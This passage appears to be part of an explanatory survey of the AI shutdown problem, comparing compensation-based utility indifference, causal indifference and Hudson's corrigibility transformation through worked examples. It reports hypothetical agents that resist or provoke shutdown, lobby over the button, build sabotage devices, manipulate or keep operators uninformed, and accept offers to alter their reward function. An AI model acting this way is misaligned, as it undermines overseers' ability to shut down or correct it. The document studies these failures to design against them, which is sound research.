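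Calculating values at the moment of the press can leave a different problem. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which an agent is trying to learn what a person values, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its reward function contains a sign error. In half of those cases, the error leads to a loss of 50 for the person. This lowers the average by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, and the person can never gain more than 2, so no strategy has a positive expected reward. If the agent has to obey a shutdown instruction and can't avoid receiving it, the person can average 0.9.

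The person can tell the agent to shut down only when it is in the button state. Carey supposes that an agent that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected from that state onwards. The agent then goes through the button state and shuts down when told to if bypassing the state would slightly reduce its reward, but it stays away if bypassing would slightly increase its reward. Carey considers the second case just as realistic as the first, since the agent might find another use for the resources that make up the button.

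Suppose the agent expects 10 if it goes through the button state and 10.1 if it goes around. The compensation makes going through worth 10 with or without a press, so the detour is still better by 0.1. The overpayment is zero. The benchmark agent would also take the detour, because the extra 0.1 is a gain in Y_0. The compensation makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed, but not to an earlier choice between places with a button and places without one.

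Increasing the compensation to match the detour doesn't solve this. If shutting down gives the agent a utility of 10.1 and carrying on gives it 10, the agent would want someone to press the button. Carey's own objection is that an agent kept exactly indifferent often has no defined choice. If the human broke every tie, the agent would defer wherever shutdown was possible, so there would be little point in giving it autonomy.

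Holtman found the same sensitivity to small differences. In one set of simulations, the agent could press or disable the button, with a side effect on that step's production. It left the button alone if production fell by 1 per cent, was indifferent if production stayed the same, and interfered if production rose by 1 per cent. Holtman proposes making interference harder. For example, an operations centre could keep sending signed messages that permit the agent to continue, and the agent would treat silence as a press. To disable that button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key.

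The compensation must also be calculated for the agent that actually exists. Holtman's first version calculated the subtracted term for an imaginary agent with U_S as its only reward function. In a simulation that allowed it, the real agent built a device that would sabotage electric production if it detected such an agent. The device never went off, because the real agent had the combined function. But it lowered the imagined value of shutting down and so raised the compensation, while the real Y_1 stayed the same. The agent then lobbied for an earlier press to collect the excess compensation. Holtman's improved version calculates both terms with the agent's real reward function in place, so the device has nothing to detect.

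### Preparing for shutdown

Once the condition holds, E[T | a] = E[Y_0 | a]. Y_1 no longer appears, so the agent will give up nothing to improve what happens after a press. Bob would refuse a route that took one extra minute but kept him close to both the bridge and the cathedral, because the direct route is worth £100 whether or not the button is pressed, and the other is worth £99.

Holtman's factory agent knows exactly when the press will come but doesn't use this knowledge. In one simulation, it stopped production in step 6 to build a line that would double its output of petrol cars. The press came at the end of that step, and the agent never used the line. In another, something was going to disable electric production at step 10, and the agent could have prevented this by building one fewer car in step 3. The agent without compensation did so, but the indifferent agent didn't and produced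 nothing from step 10 on.

Researchers disagree about whether the shutdown problem includes repairing and preserving safety measures. Thorstad leaves these to the wider subject of corrigibility. Holtman adds a sixth requirement to the original five, that the agent should maintain whatever it will need to shut down with at least minimal success. To meet it, Holtman changes U_N but not the compensation. The agent loses 10,000 at any step from which an agent pursuing U_S could earn less than 5. This penalty also applies in the imagined future without a press, so the timing of the press doesn't affect it and the agent has no new reason to lobby. With the penalty, the agent protected electric production and built a second assembly line that it could stop. Holtman points out that it would still have no reason to make a factory for petrol engines stoppable, because U_S counts only finished cars.

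Another approach is to let a little of U_S back into the agent's decisions. Armstrong and O'Rourke subtract only a fraction 1 − ε of the value of shutting down, where ε is a small number. Putting this into the equation gives

E[T | a] = E[Y_0 | a] + εE[BY_1 | a].

On the building site, leaving out the stop command gained 1 unit of U_N and lost 50 units of U_S. With ε at 0.05 and an even chance of a press, the agent would lose 0.05 × 0.5 × 50 = 1.25 by leaving it out, so it includes the command. But if a successful shutdown is worth 60, each press brings the agent a bonus of 3, and it would give up almost 1.5 units of U_N to make the press certain. Holtman tried something similar by giving the agent 90 per cent of the compensation, and the agent built the stoppable line but also lobbied a little.

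Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that this trade-off is general. For any fixed ε above zero, there are reward functions that lead the agent to deviate from maximising U_N before the switch. When ε is exactly zero, the agent has no reason to preserve the switch, and it would accept a plan in which it deletes itself and hands control to a subagent that pursues U_N for ever.

In one of Holtman's simulations, a magical cat offers the factory agent free petrol cars if it removes the compensation from its own reward function. The agent turned down four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied to delay the press. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the offer needed to reach 5,006 cars before the agent would accept. Holtman warns against making this penalty too large, because the agent might then devote excessive resources to protecting its reward function from meteorites,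 or give in to anyone who made even a barely credible threat to tamper with it.

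## When the operator knows something the calculation does not

C(h) gives the right compensation only if, given h, the press is independent of the remaining noise. An operator standing next to the machine can easily break that condition by noticing something that isn't in the logs.

Suppose a machine develops a fault in 20 per cent of runs. Carrying on is worth 10 without the fault and 0 with it, and shutting down is worth 2 in either case. The operator can hear the fault and presses the button exactly when it occurs. Since h contains no trace of the fault, the designer has to average over it:

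C(h) = (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) − 2 = 6.

The agent gets 10 in a run without the fault. If the fault occurs, the operator presses and the agent gets 2 + 6 = 8. Its expected total is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6, but the benchmark E[Y_0] is 8.

The compensation of 6 is what the agent would lose from a press in an average run, but the runs in which the operator presses are not average. When the fault is present, carrying on is worth nothing, so the agent's loss from the press is 0 − 2 = −2. This is a gain of 2, and the agent receives the compensation of 6 as well. By the identity for E[T | a], the surplus is 0.2 × (6 − (−2)) = 1.6.

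Setting the compensation to −2, the average among the cases where the operator presses, removes the surplus. This cancels the 2 the agent gained from the press, leaving the 0 it would have earned by carrying on, and its expected total is 8. The compensation needs no such correction if the operator presses at random.

| When the operator presses | Chance of a press | Average among pressed cases | Total if C = 6 |
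|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly when there is a fault | 0.2 | −2 | 9.6 |
| In 90% of faulty runs and 5% of sound ones | 0.22 | −0.18 | 9.36 |
| At random | any | 6 | 8 |
| Exactly when there is no fault | 0.8 | 8 | 6.4 |

### What the surplus rewards

Suppose the operator can hear the fault only if the agent keeps a microphone working, and otherwise presses at random. With the compensation of 6, the agent would give up almost 1.6 to maintain the microphone. Designers might welcome that, since they want the operator to be well informed. If the compensation is instead the average among pressed cases, the agent's total is 8 whether or not the microphone works, so the agent would let it fail if doing so saved even a trivial amount.

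But the same 1.6 also rewards gambling. If the agent can choose between this machine and a reliable one that is certain to earn 9, the benchmark agent takes the reliable machine, because 9 is more than 8. The agent with a compensation of 6 takes the faulty one, because it expects 9.6 if the operator presses the button whenever the machine fails. This is managing the news again, with the operator in the role of the arm that pressed the button on tails. The formula for that arm, 10q(2 − q), also gives 9.6 when q is 0.8. Waiting until the button event doesn't help this time, because h never includes the fault.

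The incentive is stronger if the agent can detect the fault and the calculation ignores what the agent knows. After hearing the fault, the agent expects 8 with a press and 0 without one, so it tries to cause a press. If it hears nothing wrong, it expects 8 with a press and 10 without one, so it would give up almost 2 to prevent a press. Including the agent's observations in h removes both motives. Any incentive that remains comes from what the operator knows and the agent doesn't.

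The surplus is badly calibrated as a reward for keeping people informed. If U_N and U_S are on the same scale, a well-informed operator raises the average result before compensation from 8 to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. The agent's surplus is 1.6, four times that gain of 0.4. If shutting down were worth 0, the operator's knowledge would not raise the average result, but the agent would still receive 1.6.

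In the last row of the table, the incentive reverses, as it did with the arm that pressed the button on heads. The agent's total is 6.4, and it would give up almost 1.6 to keep the operator ignorant. So the same compensation rewards the agent for either informing or deceiving the operator, depending on whether the operator's private information is bad or good news by the standard of U_N. A designer who wants the operator informed would do better to include that goal in U_N, much as Holtman did with readiness for shutdown.

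### One world at a time

The correct compensation includes E[Y_0 | B = 1], the average value that carrying on would have had in the runs where the operator pressed. Shpitser and Pearl (2009), in *Effects of Treatment on the Treated*, introduce this kind of quantity through a patient who has taken a painful dose of serum and wonders how likely recovery would have been on a lower one. The average recovery rate across all patients on the lower dose is a poor estimate, because people who need the higher dose may respond differently to the lower one.

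This average is on rung three of Pearl's ladder of causation because it combines an actual press with the outcome that would have followed without one, whereas E[Y | do(B = 0)] covers only a world in which something overrides the operator's decision. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (2022) points out that a decision that shares hidden causes with the reward is evidence about those causes, and that intervening on the decision destroys this evidence.

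Even so, the calculation never needs the joint distribution of Y_0 and Y_1, because the average of a difference splits in two:

E[Y_0 − Y_1 | B = 1] = E[Y_0 | B = 1] − E[Y_1 | B = 1].

The first term requires the joint distribution of B and Y_0, and the second requires that of B and Y_1. Richardson and Robins, in *Single World Intervention Graphs*, call such distributions single-world because each involves only one hypothetical setting of the treatment. A cross-world distribution, such as the joint distribution of Y_0 and Y_1, involves two settings at once.

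Richardson and Robins's method of drawing causal graphs makes the distinction visible. They split the button's single node in an ordinary graph into two. One half represents the operator's decision and keeps all the incoming arrows, including the one from the fault. The other represents the setting that the rest of the world receives. It is fixed at, say, 0 and keeps the outgoing arrows. B and Y_0 can therefore appear in the same graph, and a second graph with the setting fixed at 1 contains B and Y_1. No graph contains both Y_0 and Y_1. They intend this restriction because data, even from randomised experiments, generally determine only the single-world distributions.

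Richardson (2022), in *Introduction to Potential Outcomes*, counts the extra assumptions in the cross-world approach. With three yes-or-no variables, each of which can affect the later ones, and no hidden common causes, a structural causal model with independent noise adds 94 independence assumptions to the single-world ones. With four variables, it adds 32,423. No randomised experiment on those variables can check any of these extra assumptions. The average among pressed cases needs none of them, so its place on rung three is a poor guide to how hard it is to measure.

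### Two kinds of data

For a button with two settings, the formula takes only a few lines to derive. Split the average of Y_0 over all runs according to what the operator decided:

E[Y_0] = E[Y_0 | B = 0]P(B = 0) + E[Y_0 | B = 1]P(B = 1).

Let Y be the outcome that someone actually observes, before any compensation. In runs without a press, Y is Y_0, so E[Y_0 | B = 0] equals E[Y | B = 0]. Only one unknown is left, and solving for it gives

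E[Y_0 | B = 1] = (E[Y_0] − E[Y | B = 0]P(B = 0)) / P(B = 1).

With the fault, this is (8 − 10 × 0.8)/0.2 = 0. Subtracting the observed value of shutting down, 2, gives the compensation of −2. The designer gets E[Y_0] from runs in which someone holds the button unpressed, and the other quantities from ordinary runs in which the operator is free to choose. Nobody has to record the fault or know that it exists.

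The harvesting robot example lets us check the formula. The robot averages 6 when someone prevents the button from being pressed, and 9.2 on the half of all days when the operator chooses not to press it. The formula gives (6 − 9.2 × 0.5)/0.5 = 2.8. Counting hail days gave the same figure earlier, but this calculation needs no weather records.

Forcina (2009), in *Effect of Treatment on the Treated*, asked when anyone can calculate an average of this kind. Pearl replied that for a two-valued treatment, any method that yields the average effect on the whole population is enough. A third setting, such as "pause", breaks the derivation because it leaves one equation with two unknowns. Shpitser and Pearl give a causal graph in which observation is enough to work out a treatment's effect on the whole population but not its effect on those who took it.

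Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), show how much information a free choice can carry. In their example, a casino has two slot machines whose odds depend on whether the player is drunk and whether the machine is blinking. The same two factors determine which machine the player prefers, and the casino has set the odds so that players win only 15 per cent of the time on that machine. Inspectors who assign players to machines at random find a win rate of 30 per cent on both, which is the legal minimum. Half the players prefer each machine, so the formula gives their chance of winning on the other one as (0.30 − 0.15 × 0.5)/0.5 = 0.45. Every player would therefore do better on the machine they don't prefer, although the two machines look identical in the casino's records and in the inspectors' trial. In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard learning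 algorithm fell about 150 wins short of the best possible strategy, while an algorithm that combined the player's inclination with the casino's records fell about 1 win short.

Sometimes the designer does not need runs in which someone holds the button unpressed. Shpitser and Pearl show that reweighting the ordinary runs is enough if everything that influenced both the press and the outcome later appears in the logs. The earlier calculation from hail days did this by giving hail the weight it has on days with a press. It worked because the operator sometimes missed the hail, so some hail days had no press. The operator who listens for faults never misses one, so there are no faulty runs without a press to reweight.

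The formula divides by P(B = 1), which is zero under any policy that rules out a press. This doesn't distort the agent's incentives, because the surplus is then zero whatever number the designer chooses for C. The designer can therefore set C to any fixed number in case someone presses the button anyway. Very rare presses make C hard to estimate, but the errors have little effect on the agent's expected total. If a press comes once in 1,000 runs, an error of 0.01 in E[Y_0] changes C by 10 but changes the expected total by 0.01.

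A press that is certain also causes no problem, because P(B = 0) is then zero, the second term drops out, and E[Y_0 | B = 1] equals E[Y_0]. The 2010 and 2015 methods failed in this case.

A more serious problem is that the average among pressed cases depends on the agent's policy. Suppose the designer measures −2 while the operator is attentive and keeps using it after the operator starts pressing at random in 20 per cent of runs. The correct figure is now 6, so the agent's total falls to 8 + 0.2 × (−2 − 6) = 6.4, and it has a reason to guard the button. To keep the agent indifferent, the designer has to predict the average for every policy the agent could follow, including policies that change what the operator knows. Past runs under one policy may be poor evidence about the others.

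### Blocking presses at random

An ordinary randomised trial won't measure the average among cases where the operator chooses to press. Suppose a coin sets the button in 1,000 runs, whatever the operator wants. U_N averages 8 in the 500 or so runs without a press, and U_S averages 2 in the rest. The difference is 6, which is the same compensation that gave the agent its surplus.

To get −2, the experimenters have to let the operator decide first. The operator tries to press the button in about 200 of 1,000 runs. The experimenters record every attempt and block half of them at random before the signal reaches the agent. The runs with blocked attempts average 0 and those with unblocked attempts average 2, so the difference is −2.

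Richardson describes a medical version of this experiment, which dates back to work with Robins and Tyler VanderWeele in 2007. Whenever a patient swallows a pill, the doctor gives a harmless emetic that brings it up before any of the drug reaches the bloodstream. The doctor then knows that this patient chose the drug and what happens to such a patient without it. Bareinboim and colleagues apply the idea to decisions by interrupting people just before they act, recording what they were about to do, and then randomising what they do.

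*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) works out how far such experiments can go. It assumes that an individual case can pass through each causal mechanism only once, since nobody can run it again under other conditions. From this it derives an algorithm that determines, for a given causal graph and set of possible interventions, which counterfactual distributions an experiment can sample. If the experimenters can intervene between the decision and its effect, they can sample B together with Y_0. They can never sample Y_0 together with Y_1. A blocked press therefore shows what carrying on was worth in that run, but not what shutting down would have been worth. The experiment can confirm that a compensation is right on average among pressed cases, but it can't confirm the exact difference for any one run.

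The intervention requires a point where the experimenters can change what the agent receives without changing what the operator decided. In an example from Raghavan and Bareinboim, auditors suspect that software for issuing speeding tickets is biased against certain car colours. They change the car's colour in the video footage, so the software responds to the new colour, but the traffic in the footage has already responded to the real one. For a shutdown button, the wire to the agent would be such a point, provided it carries everything the agent learns about the press.

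In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) ask which further counterfactual quantities can be calculated once such data exist, and what bounds the data place on the rest.

A blocked press is not as harmless as the emetic. The operator may notice that the machine is still running and cut the power. The experimenters then learn what happens after a failed press, which may differ from what happens when nobody tries to stop the machine. A false "stopped" light would prevent that reaction, but the operator may then go home, which also changes the run. The experiment also overrides the operator in the runs where the operator saw a reason to stop. Each blocked press loses 2 units in the example but could lose far more with a real machine, so a simulator seems a better place for the experiment.

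Asking operators what they would do is safer, but they may not act as they say they would. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) raises a related objection to the casino method, that it requires information about people's inclinations that may not be available in practice.

### Rare events that press or block the button

Armstrong and O'Rourke put the blocked press into the agent's reward, so nobody has to measure anything. They first consider a reward that depends on whether people *would have* pressed the button if the agent had followed some default policy, such as doing nothing. The agent can't influence that hypothetical press, but people can't control the agent by pressing the real button. The second construction lets people do so.

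The scheme uses two quantum events, each with a tiny probability, that nobody observes directly. One presses the button automatically and the other blocks it. The agent's reward is U_S if the automatic press occurs, U_N if the block occurs, and nothing otherwise.

When the agent receives a press, it can rule out the block. An automatic press is still possible, so its actions can earn reward only through U_S, and it shuts down. Without a press, it can rule out the automatic press, so it pursues U_N. In almost every run, a person has made the decision and the agent follows it. But the agent has no motive to change that decision, because its reward depends entirely on two events that people can't affect.

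The construction eliminates the surplus in the fault example. If the two events are equally likely and unrelated to the fault, the agent expects 8 after a block and 2 after an automatic press, so its average expectation given that one of them occurs is 5, whether the operator hears every fault or none. The 8 is E[Y_0], an average over all runs, because the quantum block is equally likely whether or not the operator wants to press. The experiment with recorded intentions averages only over blocked attempts, which gives 0.

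The drawback is that the agent prepares for the wrong future. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that if the two events are equally likely and a person is about to press the button, the agent will devote half its efforts to the world in which the press fails. Suppose a press is 99 per cent certain, and the agent can either add 1 to U_S by preparing for shutdown or add 1.5 to U_N by preparing to carry on. It gives both futures equal weight, so it prepares to carry on, although that work will be useful in only one run in a hundred. The agent is also not indifferent in the sense defined earlier, because Y_1 counts for as much as Y_0. However, this equal weighting gives it a reason to keep its shutdown procedure working.

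The block can also restore the agent's motive to manipulate people. An operator who wants to press the button and finds that it doesn't work will probably try something else, which could lower U_N in one of the few worlds the agent takes into account. The agent would then benefit from persuading the operator in advance that there is no need to stop it. Its indifference to people's decisions therefore depends on the assumption that they will do nothing further when the button fails.

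## Objectives that set the button by intervention instead of compensating

Armstrong and O'Rourke's two rare events do the work of an intervention on the button. Jessica Taylor had described much the same device in 2016, in the forum post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. Taylor's agent needs no compensation at all. A hidden three-sided die takes the place of the quantum events, and U_N counts with weight q if the die blocks the button, U_S with weight 1 − q if the die presses it. Since nothing influences the die, the agent in effect maximises

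qE[U_N | do(B = 0)] + (1 − q)E[U_S | do(B = 1)].

Carey and Everitt call this causal indifference and give the two terms equal weight. The agent then maximises E[U_N | do(B = 0)] + E[U_S | do(B = 1)], which equals E[Y_0] + E[Y_1].

### One plan, two settings

The agent chooses a plan that covers both what it will do if the button is pressed and what it will do if it isn't. It evaluates this plan twice in its model of the world, once with the button fixed as pressed and once with it fixed as unpressed, and adds the two values. The calculation doesn't use the real chance of a press or the causes of one. Once the button has or hasn't been pressed, the agent follows the matching half of the plan, so it shuts down after a press.

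This removes the gain from the arm in the coin example:

| | Watch the coin | Arm that presses on tails | Arm that presses on heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 formula | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| do() inside the compensation only | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Causal indifference | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the imagined run without a press, the arm strikes the button, but the button doesn't respond. The coin still lands tails half the time, and U_N is 0 when it does. Under the earlier repairs, including So8res's tidier formula, the agent benefited from the arm because the real button still determined which utility the agent received. Causal indifference replaces that utility, too, with an average under do().

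Armstrong at first thought the causal version had this fault too, and objected in *corrigibility through stratified indifference* that causal counterfactuals allow "infinite improbability drives", another name for outcome pumps. In the comments on Armstrong's *corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, Taylor replied that only the evidential version has this problem, and Armstrong withdrew the objection. The coin example supports Taylor, as long as do() covers the whole objective.

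As with the rare events, the agent gains no surplus from an operator who can hear a fault. The faulty machine earns 8 and is worth 2 when it shuts down, for a total of 10. A reliable machine that earns 9 and is also worth 2 when it shuts down totals 11, so the agent chooses the reliable one. The designer needs only two averages and can get both from an ordinary trial in which a coin flip sets the button.

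However, the agent learns nothing from a press. Suppose it can either stop the machine at once or run it down slowly, which lowers U_S by 1. Stopping at once leaves U_S unchanged if the machine is sound and lowers it by 4 if it has the fault. Under do(B = 1), only 20 per cent of machines have the fault, so stopping at once lowers U_S by 0.8 on average, and the agent plans to do that. But the operator presses only when there is a fault, so every real shutdown lowers U_S by 4. An agent with a compensation would avoid this mistake, because after a press it maximises U_S using everything it knows, including the press.

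The weight q determines how much the agent cares about each future. With q at 1, the objective is the benchmark E[Y_0], and the agent ignores what happens after a press. With any lower weight, it also cares about Y_1, so it is not strictly indifferent, but it still has no reason to make a press more or less likely. Taylor expects an agent with q at one half to gather resources and put off important decisions until the button event, when it will learn which utility function to pursue.

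### Bad bets and resistance

The post's title refers to two remaining problems. The agent treats the state of the button as unrelated to what people want, so it accepts bets that make sense only on that assumption. Suppose the operator tries to press the button in half of all runs, and the button almost always works. The agent is offered a ticket that costs 0.4 units of U_N and pays 1 if the operator tries to press the button but it stays up. The ticket is almost worthless. Under do(B = 0), though, the operator still tries half the time and the button always stays up, so the agent values the ticket at 0.5 and buys it.

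An agent whose compensation meets the exact condition for indifference would also buy the ticket, because the ticket raises E[Y_0] by 0.1. It does so for the same reason that the agent in Armstrong's earlier objection accepted 2 units that would never arrive.

The other problem is that people may resist when the button fails, as they could with Armstrong and O'Rourke's blocking event. In Taylor's example, they resort to bombs. Suppose that bombing reduces U_N from 10 to 0 and that the operator again tries to press the button in half of all runs. E[U_N | do(B = 0)] is then 5. If the agent can manipulate people so that they never resist, at a loss of 1 unit, this average rises to 9. The agent therefore manipulates them, even though in practice the button works and people don't need to resort to bombs. Taylor thinks that asking people not to resist would be a brittle and unrealistic solution.

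Armstrong's forum post describes an odd world in which people try to change the agent's utility function, fail, panic and try again. Armstrong would prefer the agent to be indifferent between worlds in which people *choose* one utility function and worlds in which they choose the other. For a shutdown button, that would mean intervening on the operator's decision instead of on the signal. An operator who has decided not to press the button won't then try to stop the agent with a bomb. But an operator who has just heard a fault may change their mind a minute later, so the designer has to specify how long the artificial decision lasts.

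### What each method has to assume

Carey and Everitt test both methods against a standard that they call shutdown instructability. An agent meets it if all of the following hold:

- It shuts down completely, along with any subagents, if someone sets the request to "shut down".
- The human is vigilant, which means that they request shutdown whenever the information they have makes continuing worse for them than stopping.
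- Shutting the agent down leaves the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral level of utility.

The last condition prevents the agent from making itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would hesitate to stop it. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent with all three properties has at least neutral expected value for the human.

They then give conditions under which each method produces such an agent. In both cases, U_S is a penalty of k for failing to shut down after a request.

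| | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Every first policy that maximises U_N given no request keeps the human vigilant | Every optimal policy keeps the human vigilant once k is large enough |
| Ability to obey | Every such first policy leaves the agent able to obey | At least one obedient policy exists |
| Possible requests | Every policy leaves both a request and its absence possible | No condition |
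| Harmless shutdown | Holds for every policy | Holds for every optimal policy once k is large enough |
| Result | The agent obeys the requests that actually occur | The agent would obey any request, including one that its own policy rules out |

Causal indifference, like So8res's formula, has no minus sign in front of U_S, so the conditions on the ability to obey differ, and the agent on the building site includes the stop command. The condition on possible requests is not needed, because E[U_S | do(B = 1)] is defined even when nobody would ever press the button.

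The proof for causal indifference relies on a k so large that no gain in U_N can offset disobedience. Suppose U_N is always between −10 and 10, and some plan fails to shut down in 1 per cent of the runs where an intervention sets the request. That plan scores at most 10 − 0.01k, while an obedient plan scores at least −10, so any k above 2,000 rules it out. Ruling out rarer failures requires a larger k. But with k at 2,000, the agent would give up almost 2 units of U_N to reduce the chance of a failed shutdown by a tenth of a percentage point, even if it knew that nobody would press the button, because the weight on U_S doesn't depend on the probability of a press.

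Both results assume that the human stays vigilant, and Carey and Everitt give an example in which neither method ensures this. A person is equally likely to want a system on or off, and normally requests shutdown exactly when they want it off. If the system manipulates them, they make only half of these requests. Without a request, the system gets a utility of 1 for running and a bonus γ for having manipulated the person. After a request, it loses utility if it keeps running.

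Under causal indifference, manipulating the person and obeying any request scores 1 + γ, while leaving the person alone and obeying scores 1. The system therefore manipulates the person, however small γ is. Utility indifference leads to the same choice.

| | Wants it on (1/2) | Wants it off and asks | Wants it off but doesn't ask | Person's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 1 | 0 (probability 1/2) | does not occur | 1/2 |
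| Manipulation | 1 | 0 (probability 1/4) | −3 (probability 1/4) | −1/4 |

The manipulated person would be better off with no system at all. (Carey and Everitt print a payoff of −4 for the unwanted system, but their result of −1/4 requires payoffs of 1 and −3.)

The system would manipulate the person to earn γ, not to avoid a request, so it would do this even if requests had no effect. For a chatbot that maximises the time people spend with it, γ could be what it gains from flattery, which might also make people slower to switch it off. Indifference removes the motive to influence the button but doesn't stop the system from influencing it for other reasons.

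Carey and Everitt propose making obedience, vigilance and harmless shutdown constraints that the agent must satisfy while maximising its reward. This guarantees that the agent meets their standard if any policy can. But vigilance and harmlessness both depend on the human's true utility function, and a designer who could specify that function would have much less need for a shutdown button.

### Blocking the path through the button

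Causal indifference belongs to a wider family of methods. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, consider parts of the world that they call delicate. Designers find it hard to say what they want from a delicate variable, and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. Instead of trying to reward the right beliefs, the designer removes the agent's incentive to change them:

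1. The designer chooses a default action for comparison.
2. A causal model gives the values that the delicate variables would have had in this run under the default action.
3. The agent scores each candidate action by the reward it would bring if the delicate variables had those values.

The agent may still change people's beliefs as a side effect, so the method is safe only if the delicate variables are also stable. A variable is stable if actions with some other purpose are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but survives careless handling. The person's vigilance in Carey and Everitt's example isn't stable, because manipulation for the sake of γ destroys it. Farquhar and colleagues say that proving a system stable is an open problem.

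Carey and Everitt classify causal indifference as a special case that blocks the path from the agent's first decision to the shutdown request. But causal indifference sets the button to a fixed position, whereas the three steps above set a delicate variable to the value it would have had under the default action. The three steps can therefore require a coupling between outcomes under the default action and outcomes under the candidate action. Suppose the operator would press the button in half of all runs under the default action, and the candidate action gives a U_N of 10 in half of all runs and 0 in the rest, with U_S always 0. Under the three steps, the candidate scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 if the presses would occur in exactly the runs where U_N is 0, 2.5 if the presses are independent of U_N, and 0 if they would occur in exactly the runs where U_N is 10. Causal indifference gives E[Y_0] + E[Y_1]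 = 5 + 0 in all three cases.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that experiments can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step. Suppose a recommendation changes how long someone stays online today, and this affects both their opinions and their clicks tomorrow. To block only the path through opinions, the calculation needs today's time online under the default action for its effect on opinions, and under the candidate action for its direct effect on clicks. No experiment can observe both for the same person on the same day.

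### Does the definition of an incentive need rung three?

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an agent as having an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it could use that variable to affect its utility. In the paper's example, a recommender system chooses posts, which affect a user's opinion and clicks. The test for an incentive on the opinion keeps the posts that the system actually shows but gives the user the opinion that other posts would have produced. The system has the incentive if this changes the expected number of clicks.

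Suppose political posts polarise 60 per cent of users and apolitical posts 30 per cent. When the system shows political posts, polarised users click 80 per cent of the time and others 40 per cent. The click rate is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. It would be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52 if users saw the same political posts but held the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced. Changing opinions therefore adds 12 percentage points to the click rate.

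This is a nested counterfactual, because the value used in one imagined run comes from another imagined run with the same noise, so it is generally on rung three. But the calculation above used only separate averages, two for how posts affect opinions and two for how opinions affect clicks. That works if the noise behind a user's opinion is independent of the noise behind their clicks. If some hidden trait makes people both easy to polarise and quick to click, these averages don't determine the answer.

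The test doesn't need a coupling for causal indifference, because the button's real position appears nowhere in the agent's objective. Replacing that position with the one another action would have produced therefore changes nothing in any run. Everitt and colleagues also give a graphical criterion, which allows an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. Setting the button by intervention breaks this chain.

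An agent can also have an instrumental control incentive that none of its available actions lets it exploit. Suppose the faulty machine's compensation is set for each policy to the average among pressed cases. The agent's total is then 8 whether or not it maintains the microphone. If the compensation is kept at −2, its value with a working microphone, but the operator's presses are replaced with random ones in 20 per cent of runs, the total falls to 6.4, as before, so the button passes the test for an incentive. The agent can't bring about this combination, because switching off the microphone also changes the compensation to 6. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes a related distinction between an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether control over a variable would benefit or harm an optimal agent, and an intention, which concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its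 policy.

### Predicting the value of a rejected update

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* intervenes on the agent's response to an instruction instead of on the button. It covers any update to the agent's goal and treats shutdown as a change to the goal of stopping immediately. It modifies the agent's original goal as follows:

1. Every action comes in two versions, one that accepts any update and one that rejects it at no cost.
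2. The agent predicts how much value each action would bring under its original goal if it rejected updates.
3. It immediately receives this prediction as its reward, whichever version it chooses, plus a bonus δ if it chooses to accept. It gives no weight to later rewards.

Suppose finishing a task is worth 10, unplugging the off-switch costs 1, and the operator is certain to ask the agent to stop. Under the original goal, the agent gets 10 by rejecting the request, 9 by unplugging the switch and 0 by accepting. With the bonus δ set to 0.5, the transformed goal gives it 10.5 for doing the task and accepting, 10 for doing the task and rejecting, and at most 9.5 for unplugging the switch. The agent therefore leaves the switch alone and stops when asked. The bonus doesn't depend on whether an update arrives, so the agent has no reason to provoke one.

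The prediction is on rung two. Before the agent sees the result of an action, it averages over what would follow from the present state if it took that action and rejected updates. The agent therefore needs neither the noise of the actual run nor a coupling. It can also learn from runs in which no update arrives, because accepting and rejecting then have the same effects. An error in the prediction doesn't weaken the reason to accept, since both versions use the same number. Hudson adds that the agent can't profit from changing its own beliefs or goal, because the reward arrives before the action takes effect.

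Hudson proves that the transformed agent accepts updates and otherwise acts as it would have under the original goal. This holds if the goal places no value on its own survival, changing the goal affects the world only through what the agent does, and the agent can reject updates without loss. If people would respond to a rejected update by cutting the power, the prediction falls, and the agent again has a reason to stop them from asking. The prediction also leaves out everything that happens after the agent accepts an update, so the agent doesn't prepare for one. Hudson's extension to subagents adds a penalty for building any that resist updates, but it assumes that the designers know in advance which actions would create such subagents.

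Hudson tested the idea in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent earned a reward of 32 for reaching a goal, but two tiles on the way each shut it down with 90 per cent probability. Only one of the tiles was a legitimate shutdown signal. The agent could disable either tile by pressing a button, and could also ignore the legitimate signal. Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times.

In the other grid world, the agent earned 1 for each piece of fruit, ripe or unripe. Picking a supervised unripe fruit had a 90 per cent chance of triggering an update, and an agent that accepted the update then picked only ripe fruit. Hudson trained each kind of agent 32 times and tested it in 1,024 random environments at each density of fruit. The table gives the percentage of test runs in which the agent accepted a shutdown or an update.

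| | Shutdown, both tiles active | Shutdown, only legitimate tile active | Fruit on 60% of tiles | Fruit on 40% | Fruit on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original goal | 6.3 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Small reward for being updated | 6.3 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Large reward for being updated | 9.4 | 9.4 | 96.4 | 88.0 | 74.4 |
| No option to reject | 0 | 1.6 | 30.0 | 47.9 | 64.5 |
| Transformed goal | 89.1 | 92.2 | 97.7 | 98.2 | 95.0 |

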